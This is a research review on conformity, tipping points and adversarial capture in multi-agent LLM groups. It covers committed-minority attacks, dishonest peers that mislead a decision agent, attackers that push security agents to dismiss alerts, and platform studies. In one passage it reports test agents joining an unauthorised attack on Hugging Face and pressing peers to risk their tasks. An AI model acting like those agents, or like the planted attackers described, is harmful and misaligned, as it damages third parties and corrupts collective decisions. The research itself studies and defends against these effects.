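The prompt may have made the first group's switch look more permanent than it otherwise would. Once all the listed agents agree, the prompt no longer mentions the other option, so no agent can choose it. For K = 2 and h = 0.1, the theory predicts about two dissenters among 50 agents in the misaligned state, and none about one sixth of the time. Such a group would soon become unanimous by chance and stay that way. On renewable energy, at least one ordinary agent must have held out against the 225 committed agents, because the group could not have recovered otherwise.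 Repeating the first test with a prompt that always names both options would show how much of the permanence comes from conformity.

### The hysteresis sweep and the predicted tipping points

To look for hysteresis, De Marzo and colleagues gradually changed the number of committed agents in a group of 50 ordinary Gemma 3 27B agents. They started with 30 agents committed to biological sex classification, reduced these to zero, increased the number committed to gender self-identification from zero to 30, and then reversed the process. The group kept its current answer until the opposing minority reached a certain size, then switched abruptly. It switched at different points in the two directions, as the theory predicts.

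They ran such sweeps on all the models and compared the observed tipping points with those predicted from each model's K and h. The observed values scatter around the predictions but follow them closely on average, although the paper gives no figure for the typical error. This is a more demanding test than fitting a curve to a debate, because K and h came from single agents, not the sweeps.

The sweeps may have been too fast for the groups to settle. After each change in the number of committed agents, the experimenters waited 50 steps and then measured opinion over the next 25. If a step is one agent's revision, as it is elsewhere in the paper, more than a third of the agents would not have revised their answer when measurement began. A group that lags like this changes its answer late in both directions, so it can produce a loop even if it has only one stable state. The lag would also push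 the observed tipping points beyond the predicted ones, while chance fluctuations would make groups tip early, so the two errors may partly cancel.

The withdrawal test is better evidence of a lasting change, because the group kept its new answer when nobody was pushing it any more.

### Whether fewer than 10% can be enough

In their discussion, De Marzo and colleagues write that "in some cases" fewer than 10% adversarial agents are enough to tip groups of 50 or more. They do not name the models or topics, and the figure is far below the 70% in their demonstration. If it is a ratio to ordinary agents, like their other figures, it means fewer than five adversarial agents for every 50 ordinary ones.

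They add that this happens for opinion pairs deep in the metastable region, but their equation suggests that it happens near the edge. For an unbiased group, a ratio of 10% is enough only if K is below about 1.5. At K = 3, much deeper in the region, the required ratio is 32%, or 17 committed agents for 50 ordinary ones. A bias against the attackers' option raises these numbers further. (These values, like the others in this subsection, are calculated from the equation.)

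A small minority can also succeed if it pushes a group towards the option its members already prefer. For K = 2 and h = 0.2, it takes about 20 committed agents to move a group of 50 away from that option, but only three to bring it back. A group is therefore easier to rescue than to corrupt if its members' bias is good, but the reverse is true if the bias is harmful.

The gender question is unlikely to be one of the cases below 10%. When 70% of the agents started on the side of biological sex classification, some groups ended on that side and others on the opposite side, so the watershed was probably close to 70%. At that value, the theory predicts a tipping point of 20 committed agents if K is 2 and 33 if K is 3. The 35 agents in the demonstration may not have been many more than the attack needed.

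### Critical minorities in the naming game

In the naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time and sees only its own recent meetings, so the group cannot see how large a committed minority is. Ashery and colleagues tested whether such a minority could still overturn an established convention. Every ordinary agent began with a memory full of successful meetings in which both players had chosen the conventional letter, either M or Q. The committed agents always chose the other letter.

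The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that changed the group's letter, with their share of the whole group in brackets. Groups of all four models favoured the letter M when they started with empty memories.

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
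| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure. In a Llama 2 group, committed agents had to make up two thirds of the group to overturn M. Ashery and colleagues cite similar experiments with people, in which the threshold was 25%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to that threshold both for overturning Q and for overturning M, so the human result is a poor guide to what a particular model will do.

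The agents' first choices were close to neutral, so the difference between the two columns comes from how the models respond to their history.

The 2% figure deserves some caution. It represents one committed agent in a group of 48. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings, while agents using the other models remembered five, so each meeting with the committed agent filled a third of an agent's memory instead of a fifth. This experiment also had only three runs, compared with ten for each of the others.

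The other thresholds depend on a time limit, because Ashery and colleagues counted a change only if the group completed it within 30 rounds, with 95% of recent meetings successful. A smaller minority might have succeeded given more time, as theory suggests for minorities just below the tipping point. Below the threshold, the groups stayed in a mixed state in which the committed agents kept using their own letter.

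### Forecasting the effect of an attack

Magistrali and Shani used records of groups without attackers to try to predict how a group would respond to an attack. Their agents decided in pairs whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and the attackers always chose to dismiss it. The prompt rewarded agents for matching their partner, so the experiment measured which choice they conformed to, not whether they would conform without being asked.

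The forecast starts with a response curve, g(d), which is an honest agent's average chance of dismissing the alert when d of its last five partners dismissed it. Magistrali and Shani measured this curve in groups where all the agents were honest. They then worked out how often an honest agent would meet a partner who dismissed the alert. In a group of N agents with k attackers, where honest agents dismiss the alert with probability m, this chance is:

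φ = [k + (N − k − 1)·m] / (N − 1)

With four attackers among twelve agents and m = 0.66, an honest agent would meet a dismissal about 78% of the time. If the five remembered meetings are independent, the number of dismissals among them follows a binomial distribution. Averaging the response curve over that distribution gives the honest agents' next dismissal rate:

F(m) = Σ (5 choose d)·φ^d·(1 − φ)^(5−d)·g(d), for d from 0 to 5

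The forecast is the value of m for which F(m) = m. Magistrali and Shani recorded their forecasts before running the attacks. In the first test, they used a slightly simpler formula for φ that counted each agent among its own possible partners. The table compares forecast and measured dismissal rates, in percent, for that test and part of a second one. Without attackers, honest agents dismissed the alert about 53% to 54% of the time.

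| Test | Agents | Attackers | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 2 | 59.9 | 60.6 |
| First | 12 | 4 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| First | 12 | 5 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| Second | 12 | 4 | 66.3 | 63.3 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 71.0 | 68.1 |
| Second | 48 | 24 | 70.7 | 67.4 |

All the forecasts in the first test were accurate to within one percentage point. Magistrali and Shani had set a tolerance of five points, which even a constant guess of 65% would have met. The forecasts had an average error of 0.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the constant guess.

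The forecasts in the first test were extremely accurate partly by luck, because their two sources of error, the response curve and the assumption of independent meetings, had opposite signs and largely cancelled. In the second test, the forecasts were about three points too high whenever there were attackers. Both tests measured the same attack, four attackers among twelve agents, and their results differed by 2.5 points. The forecasts are still useful, because the same curve from groups of 12 predicted the average behaviour of groups of 48 fairly well.

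A forecast based on isolated agents did much worse, overestimating dismissals in an honest group by 18 points. De Marzo and colleagues successfully predicted tipping points from single agents, but their agents had no memory and saw the whole group's current answers in one list, which an experimenter can reproduce exactly when testing one agent. The histories in a game of repeated meetings are harder to reproduce because they depend on the agent's own earlier choices and on the order of events.

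All these groups ran Llama 3.1 8B. When the experimenters gave the same alerts to Qwen, Gemma and Phi models, the answers varied too little to estimate a useful response curve. The alert in the table was deliberately borderline, so a higher dismissal rate did not mean the agents made more mistakes.

### Average behaviour and capture

The paper's accurate forecasts are of the average dismissal rate, not of the "adversarial capture" in its title. Magistrali and Shani define capture separately, counting a group as captured when at least 75% of the honest agents' latest decisions are dismissals at the end of three consecutive rounds.

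Capture was harder to predict. In the first scan, with four runs per setting and 20 rounds of attack, the number of captured groups was 0, 0, 2, 4, 2 and 4 as the number of attackers rose from one to six. The drop at five attackers may come from rounding in the definition of capture, which requires six honest agents to dismiss the alert whether there are four attackers (six of eight, or 75%) or five (six of seven, or 86%).

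Magistrali and Shani also simulated how many groups an attack would capture and how quickly. For four attackers among 12 agents, they expected four to eight captures in eight runs and observed three. For 16 attackers among 48 agents, they expected a median capture time of 11 to 58 rounds and observed six. Several results fell outside the expected ranges, even though the ranges were wide.

Groups met the definition of capture with no attackers present in one of eight runs in the main experiment and in three of eight in a repeat. Capture in this sense can therefore be a chance fluctuation and does not show that a group has moved to a second stable state. Magistrali and Shani looked for warning signs, such as larger fluctuations shortly before capture. With false alarms limited to 10%, an alarm based on the size of these fluctuations gave advance warning of only one of 18 captures.

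The groups recovered after the attackers were gone, whereas De Marzo's group stayed flipped. Replacing the six attackers with honest agents brought average dismissals back to about 53%, whether the attackers had been present for 5 or 30 rounds. In another test, the experimenters removed the attackers without replacing them. All four groups left the captured state within nine rounds but returned to it for a while about 50 rounds later. With only six agents left in each group, five could more easily dismiss the alert at the same time by chance.

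### Numbers against capability in political debates

Committed agents in the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues have equal influence because they provide only a name and an answer. In a debate, one good argument may have more influence than several bad ones. Choi and colleagues tested this by varying the number of speakers on each side and the models behind them. Their simulated political debates also showed that centrist agents come to adopt specific stances.

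Agents running larger and smaller GPT, Claude and Qwen models argued for or against proposals on basic income, immigration, the death penalty, education and equal pay. After each of three turns, a neutral agent running GPT-4o chose the most persuasive speaker. The table shows how often, in percent, this agent sided with the proponents. Each advantage went to the proponents in some debates and to the opponents in others, so its effect can be separated from GPT-4o's own views on the topics.

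| Advantage | Proponents have it | Opponents have it |
|---|---|---|
| Two speakers against one, same model | 63.5 and 72.1 | 39.4 and 42.2 |
| Larger model, one speaker each | 74.3 | 39.8 |
| Two speakers with the larger model against one | 83.2 | 25.7 |
| One speaker with the larger model against two | 66.3 | 42.2 |

(The first row covers two separate sets of debates.)

More speakers and more capable models each helped a side win. When the two conflicted, capability had the greater effect, and a single speaker with a larger model usually beat two with smaller ones.

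The larger side's advantage may have little to do with conformity. A neutral agent that picked one of the three speakers at random would side with the pair 67% of the time, which is close to the result for two speakers against one. The pair may also have had more chances to speak, and so made more arguments. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving both sides the same total text and asking the neutral agent to choose a position instead of a speaker.

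The effect of capability holds despite this objection. A random choice would favour the side with two small-model speakers, yet GPT-4o usually preferred the other side. Choi and colleagues measure capability by model size, but larger models may write more persuasively without having better arguments. These political questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o followed the better argument or the more polished one.

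### One decision-maker and five peers

When a question has a right answer, we can tell whether an agent was wrong to be persuaded. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies a representative agent that reads the answers and reasons of five peers before making the final decision. The researchers told between zero and five of the peers to argue for the same wrong answer, while the others tried to answer correctly.

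The questions came from three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro contains difficult questions with ten options, and MetaTool tests whether a model can recognise when it needs a tool and choose the right one. BBQ tests for social stereotypes. Some of its questions give enough information for a definite answer, while for others the right answer is that there isn't enough to tell.

The accuracy of most representative agents stayed fairly stable when one or two of their five peers were dishonest, but collapsed when three were. When all five peers were dishonest, Gemma 3 12B was correct less than 10% of the time. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell with the first dishonest peer and declined steadily with each one added. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, also dropped sharply once dishonest peers formed a majority.

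The experiment measures a response curve like those of De Marzo and colleagues, but for answers that come with reasons. The sharp fall at three peers is not a phase transition in the theory's sense, because there is only one decision and the peers never react to it, so nothing can build up over several rounds.

The instructions probably account for some of the conformity, because they asked the representative agent to combine its peers' views into one conclusion and to choose an answer based on their responses. An agent that follows three of five peers is doing roughly what the prompt requested. The result still matters for developers because many systems use an agent to summarise the work of others. However, it does not measure how readily a model gives up its own answer when the prompt does not ask it to draw on its peers' responses.

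On BBQ, the effect of dishonest peers depended on whether the text contained a definite answer. When it did not, and the right answer was "unknown", representative agents resisted one or two dishonest peers but gave way quickly to a majority. When it did, even one dishonest peer reduced accuracy, but accuracy fell more gradually as their number grew, so clear evidence gave some protection against a majority.

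### Who argues, how long and in what style

Ko and colleagues next changed which models ran the dishonest peers. When the representative agent ran Qwen2.5 7B, more capable dishonest peers misled it more often. In one example, a single dishonest peer running Qwen2.5 14B persuaded it to reject the correct answer given by four peers running Qwen2.5 7B. This example was chosen for illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

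When the representative agent ran Qwen2.5 14B, it was generally more accurate if its dishonest peers ran a different model, even a more capable one, than if they ran Qwen2.5 14B too. On several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B misled Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents are more easily persuaded by arguments from their own model family. GPT-4o may also have argued less convincingly for answers it identified as wrong. Comparing the same arguments, equally strong but written in different styles, would help separate these explanations.

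The researchers tested the effect of length by increasing a single dishonest peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. On BBQ, the longer argument lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B by about three to four percentage points. Qwen2.5 14B lost about ten points on questions with a definite answer but almost none on those where the right answer was "unknown".

Ko and colleagues compare this to people's tendency to mistake a talkative person for a competent one. But a longer text can also contain more claims, including invented evidence. A control that makes the same claims in more words would show whether length alone matters.

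They also asked three dishonest peers to emphasise their credibility, their logic or an emotional appeal. None of these styles made the peers more effective against Qwen2.5 7B, and in some cases the peers became less effective. Against Qwen2.5 14B, credibility and logic worked better than neutral arguments on MMLU-Pro. All three styles reduced its accuracy by up to seven points on BBQ questions where the right answer was "unknown", but had no effect on those with a definite answer.

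The models in these tests were small or old by late 2026, apart from a limited check with o4-mini, which was also more than a year old. The 14B model was more sensitive to style, but a comparison of two models from one family cannot show that persuasion becomes more effective as models improve.

### Where counting answers is not enough

A count of answers can predict a group's behaviour when the agents see only those answers. Magistrali and Shani tested what happens when attackers also give arguments. In groups of twelve with three attackers, the honest agents' dismissal rate rose by 7 percentage points when the attackers gave no reasons and by 21 points when they gave a reason for each dismissal. The attackers' number, choices and job title were the same in both cases, so a forecast based only on the number of attackers would be the same for both. The sample was small, with four runs for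 the attackers that gave no reasons and eight for those that did.

Arguments also had some effect when the right decision was clear. In another test, the prompt explicitly forbade dismissing an alert if a required record was missing. Honest agents broke this rule about 1.1% of the time. Six silent attackers among twelve agents left this rate unchanged, while six that gave reasons raised it to 4.9%. The forecast predicted almost none of this increase. Still, the agents were much harder to sway with a clear rule than with the borderline evidence in the earlier tests.

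The forecasts failed more broadly when honest agents could also read each other's reasons. As the number of attackers increased from one to six, the average dismissal rate stayed between 41% and 52%, with little upward trend. The forecast based on counts predicted higher rates throughout.

The theory could be extended by giving each committed agent a weight w, so that its message has as much influence as w ordinary answers. The ratio z in the tipping formula then becomes w·z. In the earlier example with K = 2 and h = 0.1, 15 committed agents could tip 50 ordinary ones. With w = 3, five would be enough. This value of w is only an illustration, as nobody has measured such a weight for these groups.

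Ko and colleagues' results suggest that a single weight would not be enough. The same increase in length had a large effect on Qwen2.5 14B for one type of BBQ question and almost none for the other, and the effect of a style depended on both the model and the question. An argument can also change how much the next agent trusts the evidence, or give it a reason to reject the majority's answer. A useful forecast would therefore require measuring how agents respond to particular messages on particular questions, which takes far more data than counting how many peers chose each option.

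## Observations of agents interacting outside the laboratory

Agents also copy each other outside the laboratory, but the evidence is harder to interpret. It comes mainly from two social networks for AI agents, Moltbook and Chirper.ai, and from a small public wiki where OpenAI's test agents exchanged notes. The wiki gives the clearest evidence of copying, but that kind of copying would not by itself produce a critical threshold.

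### Who posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit but intended only for AI agents. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment on each other's posts and vote on them. People set up the agents with software called OpenClaw and give them instructions, and the agents can then read and post without further help.

In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months. About 185,000 agents, 12% of the 1.5 million registered accounts, wrote them. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that.

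Nobody can reliably tell which posts agents wrote on their own initiative. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an account was autonomous. De Marzo and colleagues argue that there is too much activity for people to direct each interaction, which is probably true, but people could still use scripts or shared instructions. Someone with 88 agents can tell all of them to promote the same product, and their agreement would then not be evidence of conformity.

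### Whether Moltbook agents influence each other

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such influence in about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's first two weeks. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar lists, and then ran three tests:

- For agents with at least ten posts, they compared the earlier half of the posts with the later half. The later posts were no closer to the average of the whole site.
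- They checked whether agents wrote more posts like their own most popular ones. The agents did so no more than they would have if the votes had been shuffled at random.
- They compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. The later posts were no more similar to the one it had commented on.

These results suggest that agents kept to their own subjects, but are weak evidence against conformity. An agent could adopt the majority's opinion in a discussion about nuclear power and then go back to posting about cooking. The tests would miss this because they cover an agent's later posts, not its comments in the discussion. The third test also requires 40 posts from an agent within two weeks, so it covers only very active agents, whose subjects changed least. Before the analysis, Li and colleagues also removed identical posts that appeared more than 1,000 times.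 Most of these may have been spam, but the filter would also remove the most obvious form of copying.

*MoltNet* (2026) reports more influence in a month of data on 148,000 agents. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the habits of particular communities, and objected when others broke those habits. Later replies were also more hostile in discussions with hostile early posts. The two studies may both be right, because an agent can adopt a community's style and tone while keeping its own subjects. The pattern of hostility could also arise without agents reacting to each other's tone, because a divisive topic can provoke both hostile posts and hostile replies.

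Votes on Moltbook are nearly unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues counted 13.5 million votes in one set of posts, and only about 0.3% were downvotes, which gives a collective opinion m of about 0.99. But language models tend to be agreeable, so agents might well vote this way without seeing anyone else's vote.

On Moltbook, posts with discussions ten times as long also have only about six times as many upvotes on average, whereas on Reddit upvotes grow roughly in proportion to discussion length. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including a rise in downvotes and the popularity of the author, but did not find the cause. They attribute Moltbook's overall patterns to agents following majorities and preferring popular content, but this interpretation rests on other studies because they did not measure how an agent's choice depended on what the majority had chosen.

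### Peer influence on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is an older network for AI agents, similar to X. Its users write a short description of an agent and can then only watch what it does, so direct human control is less of a problem than on Moltbook. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) covers about 20,000 English-language agents on the network from May 2023 to April 2024. Every week, GPT-4o mini scored the language of each agent's posts from 0 (stereotypically masculine) to 100 (stereotypically feminine).

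Agents tended to follow others with similar scores. This could be because agents choose to follow similar accounts or because they become more like the accounts they follow. To separate the two, Fadaei and colleagues modelled new connections and changes in language separately. In the first eight weeks, a one-standard-deviation difference between two agents' scores lowered the odds of a new connection by 17.5%. Between weeks 17 and 32, agents were slightly more likely to follow accounts that differed from them.

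To estimate influence, the researchers related the weekly change in an agent's score to the previous week's average score of the accounts it followed. An agent and the accounts it follows can influence each other at the same time, which would distort this estimate. To avoid this, the researchers used only the part of the average they could predict from accounts two steps away, which the agent did not follow. This method, called instrumental variables, works only if those distant accounts affect the agent solely through the accounts it follows.

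The estimated influence was statistically significant in two of seven periods. A one-standard-deviation rise in the followed accounts' average changed an agent's weekly shift by 0.07 standard deviations in weeks 33–40 and by 0.25 in weeks 41–48. The assumption behind the method may not hold, because the site also suggested posts and accounts to agents, and these suggestions could have included the accounts two steps away or their posts.

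Even if the estimates are right, this influence did not lead to consensus. The average score stayed slightly above the midpoint all year, and the agents continued to differ widely. The models behind these agents were also several generations old by late 2026.

### Copying on a public wiki

Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, OpenAI's test agents made thousands of edits to a few small German wikis. Each agent was taking a timed test on public statistics and left notes that could help other agents taking the same test. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, and they had no memory of earlier runs. In September, four independent researchers published the complete record.

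The record includes each page's text at the time of every edit, so it shows what an agent could have read before writing. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) used this record to study 1,201 usernames, which roughly correspond to agents. The paper examined which page an agent wrote on, what the agent called itself and how it worded its message.

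In all three cases, agents chose an option about as often as it appeared in what they could see. A page that received 20 of the latest 100 edits attracted about a fifth of the agents joining an existing page. If 20% of recent usernames contained the word "Scout", so did about 20% of new ones. The same held for wording, such as whether to call the fourth question "R4" or "#4". When the majority on the page used one form and the majority of recent edits elsewhere used the other, agents used the page's form 72% of the time.

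For wording, De Marzo and colleagues fitted this rule:

P(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB)·ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A in what the agent can see. The constants μA and μB are the chances that the agent writes A or B out of habit, whatever it sees. On the scale used for collective opinion, the rule becomes:

P(A) − P(B) = (μA − μB) + (1 − μA − μB)·m

This is a straight line with a bias of B = μA − μB and a conformity of K = 1 − μA − μB. The conversion and the calculations from it are not in the paper. The fitted constants give a K of about 0.91 for terms coined on the wiki, 0.77 for pairs of near-synonyms and 0.72 for habits such as capitalisation. K cannot exceed 1 under this rule, so there is no critical threshold, metastable state or tipping point. Copying still amplifies a bias by a factor of 1/(1 − K), or about 11 for the coined terms.

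The first message on a page can also have a large effect that fades only slowly, even without a threshold. Suppose that each new use of a coined term follows the rule and that every earlier use on the page counts equally. After 100 uses, the expected share of "R4" would be about 68 percentage points higher if the first writer had used "R4" than if it had used "#4". For capitalisation and similar habits, the difference would be about 30 points.

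These values of K are lower than many laboratory estimates, which are often around 2. The agents on the wiki may have conformed less, since nobody asked them to pick a side. But the method could also make a steep S-shaped curve look like a straight line. The record shows only what an agent could have read, and errors in estimating what it did read flatten the curve. Averaging over agents with different habits also flattens it.

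Some of the apparent copying may also come from the agents' tasks. For example, the OECD was a source of test questions, so agents had a reason to put "OECD" in their usernames even if they had seen no other usernames. De Marzo and colleagues treat the word's spread on 20 June as a passing fashion. Agents that wrote on the same page also often had the same task. Shared tasks are a weaker explanation for arbitrary choices such as "R4" or "#4".

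The wiki results also weaken the case that agents on Moltbook follow the majority. On both sites, a few pages or posts attracted most of the activity, but this can happen even when agents have no preference for popular pages. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the pattern for the wiki with a simulation in which agents either started a new page or picked one of the latest 100 edits at random. In the simulation, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten usernames, compared with 9.7% in the wiki's record.

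OpenAI's agents also influenced each other in July 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". The report also found that some agents had pressed others to risk failing their own tasks for the group. METR did not set out to measure conformity, and many of the agents shared a goal that could have led them to join regardless of how many others did.

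### What observation cannot settle

Copies of one model, or agents with the same instructions, can agree without influencing each other. Laboratory experiments can check for this by, for example, swapping the names of the options or asking each agent again without its peers. These checks require control over the agents' prompts, so someone who only has a platform's records cannot run them.

Researchers also do not know which agents influence which. A list of followers shows whose posts an agent might read, and a comment shows that the agent probably read at least one post, but neither shows what else was in its prompt. Two agents that never interact may agree because they both read the same highly ranked post. A study that counts unread posts as influences will tend to underestimate the effect of the posts an agent did read.

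Finally, there is no comparison group of similar agents that saw no peers. The shuffled votes used by Li and colleagues and the distant accounts used by Fadaei and colleagues are partial substitutes. A platform's operator could do better by hiding earlier comments from randomly chosen agents and comparing their replies with those of agents that saw the comments. This would measure influence directly, without requiring knowledge of the agents' models or instructions.

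### Planted agents on real platforms

None of these studies documents planted agents tipping a deployed group from one consensus to another. De Marzo and colleagues warn that anyone who writes on a wiki page early could steer the agents that read it later. The strong effect of the first message makes this plausible, but they infer the risk from how agents copied each other and did not observe anyone exploiting it.

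De Marzo and colleagues warn that false information on Moltbook could persist indefinitely and reach the whole population through a few well-connected agents. They base this on a theory of epidemics in which a single contact can be enough to spread an infection. But an agent that follows the majority is unlikely to adopt a false claim until it has seen it from many peers. Conformity could therefore slow the spread, at least while few agents hold the false belief.

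An attacker might do better by controlling the accounts with the most reach. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports that a small minority of agents have most of the followers, and *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that a few very active agents strongly shape the site. But Li and colleagues found that the most influential agents changed from day to day during the first two weeks. Having many followers also does not show that an agent changes anyone's opinion.

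Spam on Moltbook is the nearest thing to a natural test of whether agents adopt claims that bots repeat. De Marzo and colleagues found that bots had flooded about 34,000 posts with repetitive comments. These posts were 0.8% of the total but held about half of the stored comments. The researchers excluded these posts to keep spam from distorting their results, so their analysis does not show whether ordinary agents repeated the bots' claims. Comparing what those agents wrote before, during and after a flood could show whether they changed their position and whether the change lasted.

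## Experiments on preventing a biased consensus

Most measures against a biased consensus either weaken the agents' conformity (K) or try to cancel their bias (B). The table lists what each measure changes in the equation and what drawbacks it has.

| Measure | Effect in the equation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the temperature | Lowers K and B together, if sampling is the main source of noise | Less reliable individual answers |
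| Raise top-p | Brings back unlikely answers | Occasional stray answers |
| Show each agent fewer peers | Lowers K if influence adds up over peers, and adds noise | Agents see fewer corrections |
| Prompt for less sycophancy | Lowers K | Agents may also resist good advice |
| Show confidence | Unclear | Longer prompts |
| Mix models | Averages different response curves | Several models to run and measure |
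| Hide who gave which answer | Lowers the weight of peers' answers relative to the agent's own | Agents cannot favour experts |
| Vote without debating | Sets K to 0 and leaves B unchanged | No exchange of arguments |

### Debate settings

Okawa tested several of these measures on the symbol task, with 20 runs per setting. The effect of temperature is the hardest to interpret, because a higher temperature also reduces agreement among agents that ignore each other.

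Top-p is a filter that keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. Okawa treats a higher top-p as more noise and reports that it weakens the consensus. On a two-option question, however, the filter only affects agents that are nearly certain. At a top-p of 0.9, an agent that would choose A 60% of the time still does so, but one that would choose A 92% of the time now always chooses it. The filter therefore doesn't change the response curve near an even split or the threshold at K = 1.

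A low top-p can still make a biased consensus permanent. For K = 2 and h = 0.1, about 3.5% of the agents in the metastable state would dissent at any time. If every prompt gave the same probabilities, a top-p of 0.95 would remove this dissent, and the group could never leave that state. Setting top-p to 1 avoids this and has little downside.

Okawa limited what agents saw by connecting each pair with a fixed probability. The consensus weakened, but the cause could be lower conformity or only the extra noise.

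The results for sycophancy and confidence are harder to use. Okawa wrote seven system prompts, ranging from asking for accurate and honest information to telling the agent to please the others. More sycophancy should raise K and strengthen the consensus, yet Okawa states that all four measures (fewer peers, higher top-p, visible confidence and the sycophancy prompts) weaken it. Perhaps the last measure refers to prompts for less sycophancy.

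The paper is also inconsistent about confidence: according to a figure caption, showing confidence lowers conformity, but according to the main text, it raises conformity. Hussain and Nielbo found that models were slightly less likely to follow wrong peers who claimed to be certain, which supports the caption. But the peers in their study all made the same scripted claim, so the result may not apply to agents that report different levels of confidence.

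### Mixed models and mixed temperatures

Okawa also combined GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 in groups of three at a temperature of 1.2. As the logit bias varied, the average final opinion of mixed groups ranged from −0.5 to 0.2, compared with −0.7 to 0.5 for uniform groups. The equation for mixed groups predicted these results well from parameters fitted to the uniform groups.

Simple averaging could explain part of the narrower range. Suppose that, at one logit bias, the uniform groups of the three models end at 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. A mixed group that averaged them would end at 0.1, well inside their range. A fairer comparison would be between each mixed group and the average of the matching uniform groups. An average near zero can also occur when agreement is strong, because half of the groups may have ended at 1 and half at −1.

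For the portfolio and judging tasks, Okawa mixed temperatures instead of models. The portfolio groups had two agents at each of the temperatures 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and the judging groups had two at each of 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. The table compares them with groups whose agents all had a temperature of 1.5.

| Task | Measure | All at 1.5 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolios | Bias | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
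| Portfolios | Return relative to the market | 1.52 ± 0.11 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
| Judging | Bias | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
| Judging | Agreement with human raters | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

All four results improved slightly, but chance could explain each improvement. If the margins are standard errors, as in Okawa's plots, no difference exceeds 1.5 times its own standard error. The theory also predicts almost no benefit from such narrow mixes.

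Group size may also have differed. The original experiments used ten agents for portfolios and six for judging, whereas the mixed groups reportedly had six for portfolios and ten for judging. Okawa states that the other settings stayed the same, so either the description swaps the two tasks or the group sizes changed along with the temperatures.

### Why a second model may remove little bias

Mixing models cancels bias only if their biases differ. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models had positively correlated biases across topics. They consider this unsurprising because the models share much of their training data and have similar alignment goals.

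Suppose a group runs on a model with a bias of 0.3 towards A on some question, and a developer replaces half of the agents with a second model. Across questions, both models' biases average zero and vary equally widely. If the biases are independent, the best guess for the second model's bias on this question is 0, and the group's average bias falls by half, to 0.15. If their correlation is 0.6, the best guess is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the average falls by only a fifth, to 0.24.

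Conformity amplifies what remains. With K = 0.8 for all agents, the equation gives these results (the correlation and the other values are invented for illustration):

| Group | Average bias | Final share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| First model only | 0.30 | 85% |
| Mixed, independent biases | 0.15 | 74% |
| Mixed, correlation of 0.6 | 0.24 | 82% |

Above the threshold, even exactly opposite biases do not prevent near-unanimity. With K = 2 and biases of 0.3 and −0.3, about 97% of a large group would still settle on one option. Mixing opposite biases would leave the choice of that option to chance, so repeated decisions would no longer all favor the same one.

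A developer therefore has to measure the models' biases on the questions the group will face. Two models from different companies may share a bias on immigration and have opposite biases on investments.

### Hiding who said what

A debate prompt usually shows an agent its own last answer under one heading and its peers' answers under another. In their work on identity, Choi and colleagues removed these headings and shuffled the answers. Five copies of a model debated, each seeing one peer's answer. When an agent and its peer disagreed, the researchers recorded whether the agent adopted the peer's answer or kept its own.

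They describe the agent's choice with a simple model. Each answer has a weight that reflects the agent's prior belief in it, and the answer's source adds a further weight:

P(adopt the peer's answer) = (belief in the peer's answer + weight of the peer) / total

P(keep own answer) = (belief in own answer + weight of self) / total

Suppose there are only two answers, and an agent's belief is 3 for its own and 2 for its peer's. If it gives the peer a weight of 4 and itself a weight of 1, it adopts the peer's answer 60% of the time. If it gives both a weight of 1, this falls to 43%. Removing the labels should make the two weights equal.

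The table shows the results for medical questions from MMLU, as percentages of all disagreements.

| Model | Adopted peer's answer, labelled | Kept own, labelled | Adopted peer's answer, unlabelled | Kept own, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.0 | 19.2 | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.9 | 27.4 | 49.8 | 47.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.8 | 38.2 | 50.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 54.9 |
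| Mistral 7B | 40.4 | 48.6 | 40.8 | 47.5 |

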